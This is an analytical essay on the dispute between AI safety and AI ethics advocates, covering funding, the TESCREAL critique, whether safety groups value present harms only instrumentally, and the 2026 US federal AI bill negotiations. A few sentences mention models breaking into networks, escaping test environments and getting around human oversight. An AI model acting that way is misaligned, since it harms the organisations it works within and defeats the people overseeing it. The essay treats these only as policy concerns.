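A large gap in funding does not show that AI safety took money from AI ethics, because the money might not have gone to ethics even if AI safety had not existed. As Campos and Schiff explain, effective altruists judging their own grants constantly ask what would have happened otherwise, which they call the counterfactual. If Alice gets a grant for work that ten other teams were about to do, her grant has achieved very little, however good her results are. By the same reasoning, a grant to a safety group harms an ethics group only if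 the ethics group would otherwise have received the money.

Most of the money that goes to safety groups probably would not have gone to AI ethics groups otherwise. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from July 2026, observes that apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders have long been in the field. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly interested donors. Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy grew partly out of work on charities in poor countries, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If they lost interest in AI, their money would seem much more likely to go to malaria nets or pandemic preparedness than to DAIR.

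The main funders of AI ethics also kept giving. The Ford Foundation's 2021 grant to DAIR was worth about $330,000 a year, and its next, in August 2023, was worth $550,000 a year. The yearly amount for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $115,000 to more than $440,000 over the same period. Foundations can be slow to change direction, and these are only two organisations, but they include some of the best-known critics of AI safety. Humanity AI's pledge two years later makes it harder still to argue that donors had lost interest in present harms.

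It is more plausible that safety work displaces ethics work where both draw on one fixed budget, as they did at the American standards agency NIST. This could also happen inside AI companies, such as those that Lazar and Nelson criticised for cutting their trust and safety teams. But a company might have cut those teams to save money or avoid criticism, whether or not it also had an AI safety team.

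An unequal share can hurt ethics groups even if nobody took anything from them, because influence depends partly on relative size. If a ministry consults 20 well-staffed safety organisations and two small ethics ones, it will hear mostly about catastrophe. This is what Chen means by a "well-funded, well-connected group" that increasingly sets the terms of debate. It also fits what one researcher told Bo and colleagues about the safety groups' weight at a joint conference. There seems to be considerable truth in this version of the complaint. The natural remedy is more money for ethics, which safety advocates could support without giving up any of their own work.

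Attention has caused at least as much bitterness as money. Campos and Schiff describe how, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned about AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted similarly when the company forced out Timnit Gebru over "Stochastic Parrots". The world's press covered Hinton's warning. No fund or agenda explains the difference in attention very well, but to people who had been warning about Google's models for years, it must have seemed to confirm the distraction argument.

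### Whether the catastrophes are speculative

If the danger of catastrophe were well established, few people would call it a distraction. The critics therefore rely heavily on the claim that it is speculative, and they use that word in different senses.

Sometimes they mean that the danger is far away. Ahmed wrote that the Bletchley summit was concerned with a future "hundreds of years from now". Most safety advocates would dispute that timescale, and many do this work because they think the danger could arrive in their own lifetimes.

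More often, the critics mean that nobody has good evidence for the danger. The *Nature* editorial discussed in *Big Bang, Low Bar* called for "serious discussion about actual risks" in place of fearmongering about existential ones. A *Washington Post* article the following week called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". But *Nature*'s wording assumes that the existential risk is not an actual one, which is what the two sides disagree about.

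Bender (2026) gives a fuller reason for doubt in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies and never has. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term in the 1950s to tie together diverse projects in a grant application, and Bender says it was already marketing then. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text, match faces and generate conversation. Grouping these programs under one name, she argues, creates the illusion of one thing that can learn to do anything.

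Language models strengthen the illusion because we understand a sentence by working out what its author must have meant, so we automatically imagine a mind behind fluent text. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned people's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender thinks today's chatbots are much more complex but "at a fundamental level" still only manipulate the form of language. She adds that people judge what chatbots can do by extrapolating from limited tests, without a theory of how they produce their answers.

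Bender thinks "AI" is a label for separate technologies, not a single technology on its way to superintelligence. On this view, progress in chess programs is not evidence of progress in chatbots, and people who fear extinction are treating the label as if it named one real thing. She also thinks the label brings in money. She calls the chatbot a "parlor trick" that has been very effective at attracting investment, and cites an estimate that global investment in AI reached $252 billion in 2024. Safety and ethics groups compete for tiny sums by comparison.

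Bender's point about the label is useful. An accident with a face-matching system is no evidence about language models, and people on both sides of the debate sometimes write as if it were. But the idea that these are all separate, purpose-built systems describes older software much better than today's language models. A single commercial model can now translate a contract, write a program, run it, search the web and act on what it finds.

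The argument about whether models understand anything also matters less than it seems to, because a model that breaks into a company's network does harm either way. The risk depends on what a system does when somebody gives it a goal and access to other computers. That risk has become less hypothetical, and by autumn 2026 even AI Now's researchers were discussing real incidents, which they blamed on poor security engineering.

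Some of the money for supposedly speculative risks now also goes to concrete problems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders on Manifund's list, has announced a prize of between $5 million and $20 million for getting rival AI laboratories to inspect each other. The inspectors would look for security failures before a model's release, such as ways for the model to escape its closed test environment.

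Still, a model that escapes a test environment is far from one that kills everyone. For that to happen, AI systems would have to become much more capable, pursue something harmful, and defeat everyone who tried to stop them. Safety advocates have arguments for each step, some of them good, but the whole sequence remains a forecast. The House of Lords sensibly called catastrophic risks less likely than nearer ones while saying that nobody could rule them out, partly because there might be no early warning.

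AI ethics scholars also make forecasts. Anybody can check the error rates behind the finding that a police force's software misidentifies Black women, but the claim that AI-generated misinformation will erode democracy is a prediction about a complicated system, and is nearly as hard to test as many claims about losing control of AI. Sorting risks by strength of evidence would split each community's list of concerns, and would probably be fairer than sorting them into present and future.

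Knowing whether safety groups take money from ethics groups would not settle how much to spend on each. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero will consider $1.85 billion for safety a waste even if no ethics group lost funding, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten will think it is far too little. Neither estimate is a reason to give less to an ethics group such as DAIR.

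## The charge that present harms are treated as a means

Even a fully funded ethics group might hesitate to join a safety campaign because it distrusts the reasons for the invitation. Some critics suspect that safety advocates' concern about discrimination or exploited labour is instrumental, meaning that the advocates care about these problems only because tackling them also helps to prevent a catastrophe. These critics expect the concern to end when it stops being useful for that purpose.

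Suppose a safety advocate campaigns for audits of hiring software because the same law would let inspectors into the laboratories that build the most powerful models. If Congress then offered her the laboratory inspections alone, she would have no reason to keep fighting for job applicants. They would lose an ally even though the software still treated them the same way.

The charge therefore combines a claim about motives with a prediction about behaviour, and either can be true without the other. Someone could support audits only as a means to another end and keep supporting them for decades because they kept serving that end. Someone who sincerely cared about job applicants could still drop their cause for a problem she thought more urgent.

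### From longtermism to the ranking of harms

The most ambitious theory behind the charge comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who published a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds far beyond their present limits.
- Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement in the early 1990s.
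- Singularitarians expect a machine to improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people.
- Cosmists, in the movement's modern form, hope to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists, whose community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, try to make their own thinking more accurate.
- Effective altruists and longtermists make up the rest.

Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the ambition through transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) lists four things they say the movements share: ancestry and membership, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes such as a fixation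 on IQ, and great influence, with billionaires providing much of the money. Gebru's institute, DAIR, adds on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that people in the movement to build AGI use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

Most of this is about people who build AI. The both-and offers come mainly from people who want to restrain it, and for them the important part of the theory is the step from longtermist ethics to a ranking of harms. Torres, who used to be a longtermist, explained it to an audience in a conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

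By one estimate that longtermists use, the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future people, while about 1.3 billion people live in severe poverty today. For an effective altruist who wants to help as many people as possible, almost everyone she could help has not been born yet. By longtermist reasoning, even a tiny increase in the chance of that future outweighs anything she could do about a biased hiring tool.

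Torres had found the same reasoning in the work of Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, two leading longtermist philosophers. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres quotes them as writing that when evaluating actions we can often ignore the first 100 or even 1,000 years of effects, at least to begin with, and that "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers."

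Gebru applied the charge to workers in Kenya who had filtered disturbing material out of ChatGPT's answers. One said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. Gebru argued that somebody who takes the cosmic view sees this as a blip on the way to utopia. Torres was more cautious, saying longtermists would agree that such harms are bad but would tell people not to worry too much about them, because "there are much bigger fish to fry".

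Ranking a harm low is different from using it as a means. According to Gebru, Geoffrey Hinton said on CNN that her concerns about language models were minuscule compared with his. If so, he was ranking her concerns below his own, not pretending to share them. The charge needs a further inference. Someone who gives a present harm almost no weight in itself but campaigns against it anyway must have another reason, and for a longtermist the obvious one is the harm's effect on the far future.

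Morris argues in *What is TESCREALism* that the moral fault is violating Kant's rule against treating human beings as instruments. But Kant objected to treating people *merely* as a means. A passenger who uses a bus driver to get to work does nothing wrong, because the driver has agreed to it and gets paid. Similarly, a safety group could publicise a wrongful arrest to win an audit law without wronging the arrested man, provided that he agreed and the law would help people like him. The group would wrong him if it misled him about its aims, or used his story and then traded away the part of the law that protected him. Kant's rule is therefore a good reason to demand honesty and loyalty from an ally, but it does not require pure motives.

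### Replies to the theory

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine humanity's future and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. An outsider might not notice these shared assumptions without a label for them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist can easily worry about AI without wanting to colonise space.

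Brennan also denies that people act on the more alarming calculations. Philosophers in these circles do discuss whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify killing people, but they mostly treat the conclusion that it could as a paradox to escape. They call refusing to follow an argument to its end "getting off the crazy train". Few can say exactly why they stop where they do, which Brennan admits is embarrassing. An ethics scholar might also find it worrying, since she would be relying on her ally's good sense rather than on a principle the ally could state.

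Brennan points out that the large effective altruist funders take a "portfolio" approach, supporting some charities that mainly help people alive now and others that mainly help future people. This is good evidence that the funders care about present people for their own sake, but much weaker evidence that they care about discrimination by AI systems, because a donor can be devoted to malaria nets and have no interest in whether hiring software discriminates.

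Brennan also argues that the dispute is about facts, chiefly whether AI will become dangerous within decades. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. This is right about many safety advocates, but it goes too far, because Brennan's own example shows that philosophy can lead people who agree on the facts to very different conclusions about what to do. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated a 1-in-1,000 chance that climate change will cause human extinction. Brennan says that someone who accepts this figure and is not a longtermist should perhaps give climate change a little more priority, while a longtermist who accepts it should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

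Others attacked the history. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and returned to their objections to the acronym in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). The label "conspiracy theory" seems unfair, because the connections are real and mostly public. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and later helped to found longtermism. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post by a defender of longtermism, dismisses the equation of transhumanism with eugenics as "farcical" but calls it more reasonable to worry that some proposed routes to safety could worsen inequality.

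That concession matters more to a potential ally than the argument about eugenics does. An idea's origins are weak evidence of why someone supports a particular law today, and almost any movement has embarrassing ancestors. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* even applies the method to Gebru and Torres, tracing what they say about utopia and apocalypse to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. We can infer as little about Gebru's motives from those disputes as we can about Brauner and Chan's from the history of eugenics.

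The theory works well against a strong longtermist who applies her arithmetic consistently, because for her present harms can matter only as tie-breakers or through their effects on the future. It tells us little about a safety advocate who fears for people already alive, or about one who accepts the arithmetic in principle but still volunteers at a food bank. We have to look at what safety advocates have written and done to learn how common each kind of person is among them.

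### What safety advocates have written and done

In a 2023 issue of its newsletter, titled *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* after the longer paper it summarises, the Center for AI Safety recommends treating small problems today as "symptoms of deeper problems that could be catastrophic tomorrow". Critics could cite this as clear evidence that the organisation treats addressing present harms as a means of preventing future catastrophes.

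The context makes the sentence less damning. The Center was describing what AI developers could learn from airports, space agencies and nuclear plants, where staff investigate minor faults because they may reveal the cause of the next disaster. Developers who study present harms for that reason may also care about the people harmed. The Center then gave strict advice that many ethics scholars would welcome. It wrote that people who do not understand why a model makes certain decisions should not use it to recommend criminal penalties, choose whom to hire or approve mortgages.

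But they would probably want it for a different reason, and the difference could matter later. The Center's remedy was more research on making AI honest and transparent. Suppose this research succeeded, and a bank could explain exactly how its model decided on mortgages. If the explanation showed that the model penalised applicants from Black neighbourhoods, an ethics scholar would still want the bank not to use it. The newsletter's argument would no longer support keeping the model out, because engineers would understand it.

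Some effective altruists have raised a version of the charge themselves. In an online discussion, one worried that people on the safety side were proposing rules for narrow AI, meaning software built for a single task, purely to slow down AI development, and thought the tactic could cause a serious backlash. Another replied that the two communities should have little to fight about, since both want AI to be safe and beneficial. The first commenter gave no example of such a proposal, so the comment shows that the idea was circulating but not that anyone acted on it. The Center for AI Safety came closer to acting on it when it endorsed AI Now's proposal on training data partly because scrutiny might slow research, but it stated that reason openly alongside its others.

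The pause letter does not fit the charge very well either. Torres complained in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that the letter "says nothing about social justice" and does not acknowledge harm that companies like OpenAI had already caused. The complaint is fair, but it is about neglect. People who wanted to use social justice as cover for a campaign about superintelligence would presumably have mentioned it.

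The Future of Life Institute's later record fits the prediction better, because its 2023 licensing proposal covered discrimination but the declaration its Pro-Human coalition published in 2026 does not. An ethics scholar could reasonably suspect that the subject disappeared because it no longer helped hold the coalition together. The omission may be more innocent, since many organisations drafted the declaration and none got everything it wanted, but the result for someone who works on discrimination is much the same.

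If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about which messages move the public, campaigners who fear extinction also have an incentive to talk about other issues. An ally who knows this may doubt that a safety group's new campaign on chatbots and children is motivated mainly by concern for children.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI safety, ran one campaign that led with present concerns. In June 2026 it ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging the congresswoman Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, praised state lawmakers for "fighting for families and communities" against technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three months later ARI (2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that the most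 advanced systems pose "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Carson may care about families, extinction or both. But the group was open with Congress about its fear of catastrophe, so anyone who joined its campaign for state laws could have found out what else it wanted.

Other people hold both concerns in ways that are hard to explain as a tactic. Encode Justice campaigned on present harms before it asked for licences, and safety researchers such as Alan Chan and David Krueger signed the FAccT statement even though it proposed nothing on extinction. Brennan describes people who work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. A critic could find an instrumental reason for any of this, such as winning the trust of ethics scholars, but then no behaviour could count as evidence of sincere concern, and the charge would be impossible to test.

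### When an ally's motive matters

An invented example shows what an ethics scholar would need to know about a partner. Ruth works on discrimination and Tom on catastrophic risk. They score three proposed laws by how much each would help with present harms and with catastrophic risk. A negative score means the law would make the problem worse.

| Law | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
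| Independent audits of AI systems | +6 | +3 |
| Licences for building powerful models | −4 | +6 |
| A ban on biased face-matching by police | +5 | 0 |

The licensing law is a poor response to present harms because only the largest companies could afford the paperwork. Smaller rivals would close, and the remaining companies would have more power over their workers and customers.

Ruth and Tom agree on these scores but weigh them differently. Ruth puts 90 per cent of the weight on present harms and 10 per cent on catastrophic risk. Tom puts 20 per cent on present harms, which he cares about for their own sake, and 80 per cent on catastrophic risk. Ruth's score for the audit law is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7, and Tom's is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. They both support the law and campaign for it together.

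They then split over the licensing law, which scores −3.0 for Ruth and +4.0 for Tom, so she opposes it and he supports it. Tom has not deceived anyone. He is sincerely sorry about the harm to workers, but he thinks the reduction in catastrophic risk outweighs it. With these numbers, anyone who puts more than 60 per cent of the weight on present harms will oppose the law, and anyone who puts less will support it. Ruth could have predicted the split by asking Tom how he would trade one aim against the other, but not by asking whether he really cared about discrimination, since he does care about it.

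Priya fits the critics' description exactly. She cares only about catastrophe, but she believes that present harms weaken society and make a catastrophe more likely, so she counts every point on present harms as a quarter of a point on catastrophic risk. Her scores are 4.5 for audits, 5.0 for licences and 1.25 for the face-matching ban, each a quarter higher than Tom's scores of 3.6, 4.0 and 1.0. She will therefore support the same laws as Tom in the same order, and Ruth could work with both of them for years without seeing any difference.

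Suppose new research convinces Priya that discrimination has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. She then sees no value in the face-matching ban and will not give up an afternoon for it. Tom reads the same research and still scores the ban at 1.0, because his concern never depended on a link to catastrophe.

| Law | Ruth | Tom | Priya | Priya after the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
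| Licences | −3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Face-matching ban | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0 |

Motive therefore matters most when Ruth needs help for a long time, since beliefs about what leads to catastrophe may change in that time. A law stays in force whatever its supporters were thinking when it passed, but somebody has to defend the auditors' budget every year and fight any attempt at repeal, and Priya may not turn up. Ruth can partly protect herself by getting what she needs written into the law, such as a guaranteed share of the audit budget for discrimination cases.

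She also has to consider whether the alliance will make Tom stronger when they become opponents. Suppose working with her gives him enough influence to pass the licensing law, which would otherwise fail. Ruth still benefits overall, because she gains 5.7 from the audits and loses 3.0 from the licences. If licences were twice as damaging on present harms, she would lose 6.6 from them and the alliance would be a mistake, unless Tom had at least a 14 per cent chance of failing anyway.

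Real campaigners do not have scores like these, and some ethics scholars would refuse on principle to weigh discrimination against anything else. AlgorithmWatch objects to longtermist calculations partly for this reason. Someone who treats freedom from discrimination as a right will want to know which trades her partner would never make, and she can ask directly.

### The Great American AI Act

Congress came close to setting such a test on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft combined rules on catastrophic risk with limits on what states could do, so people who cared mostly about catastrophe had some reason to accept it, while those who cared mostly about present harms had some reason to refuse.

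The rules on catastrophe would apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies would have to publish how they judge whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. They would also have to explain how they manage the dangers of using models internally, including a model getting around human oversight. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), outside auditors would examine the companies twice a year. Breaking the safety rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

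In return, for three years the states could not regulate how developers build AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their laws on civil rights, labour and privacy. But Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter had called for both kinds of rule.

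If safety advocates valued present harms only as a means, many of them might have seen this as a good deal. They would have gained federal audits and heavy fines, and given up some rules on training data and watermarks. Labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours, as one would expect if the charge were true. But two safety groups also opposed the limits on the states. Carson called the limits a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said the states had already done "far more for Americans on issues like child safety and consumer protections".

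This is weak evidence against the charge. The draft would also have overridden the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Trahan's office described as "federalized". Steinhauser thought the federal replacement too weak to protect people from advanced AI, so someone with no interest in children or consumers could have opposed the draft just as firmly. His appeal to child safety is slightly puzzling, since most child safety laws concern how people use AI, and the draft did not override those. He may have been thinking of the limits' practical effect, which safety groups told Roll Call would be broader than the wording implies.

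Within a week the White House was offering the opposite trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for age checks online, a law against unauthorised digital copies of people, and the Kids Online Safety Act. The deal would have added protections against present harms but blocked the states' rules on frontier models. A campaigner who cared only about children online might have accepted it. Safety advocates therefore have the same reason to worry about their partners as ethics scholars have to worry about them. Anyone who supports audits mainly to stop discrimination may lose interest in the parts that deal with losing control of AI.

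The two sides stayed together. In September, senators still disagreed about how far a safety bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). That month, ARI and many other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm signed, and so did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. The signatories asked for binding federal standards, compulsory independent evaluations of advanced models, and the right of states to go further. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

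The consumer groups signed a letter that was mostly about catastrophe, and the safety groups committed to defending state laws that also protect consumers. The consumer groups seem to have conceded more, because the letter does not mention discrimination, and the minimum that the signatories asked for does not include extra protection for children who use chatbots.

The letter also does not address the hardest question, which is what the safety groups would do if they were offered strong federal standards. Suppose Congress proposed strict licensing of the most powerful models in exchange for overriding every state law on biased hiring software. A safety group that refused would give up something it badly wanted for the sake of people AI harms now.

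A law unrelated to catastrophe would be a simpler test of safety groups' motives. Tech Times reported in May 2026 that Colorado had replaced its law against AI discrimination, before it took effect, with a weaker one that only requires notice. Safety groups had little to gain by defending the original law, so a record of which groups tried to defend it would be better evidence than anything they said about the Great American AI Act.
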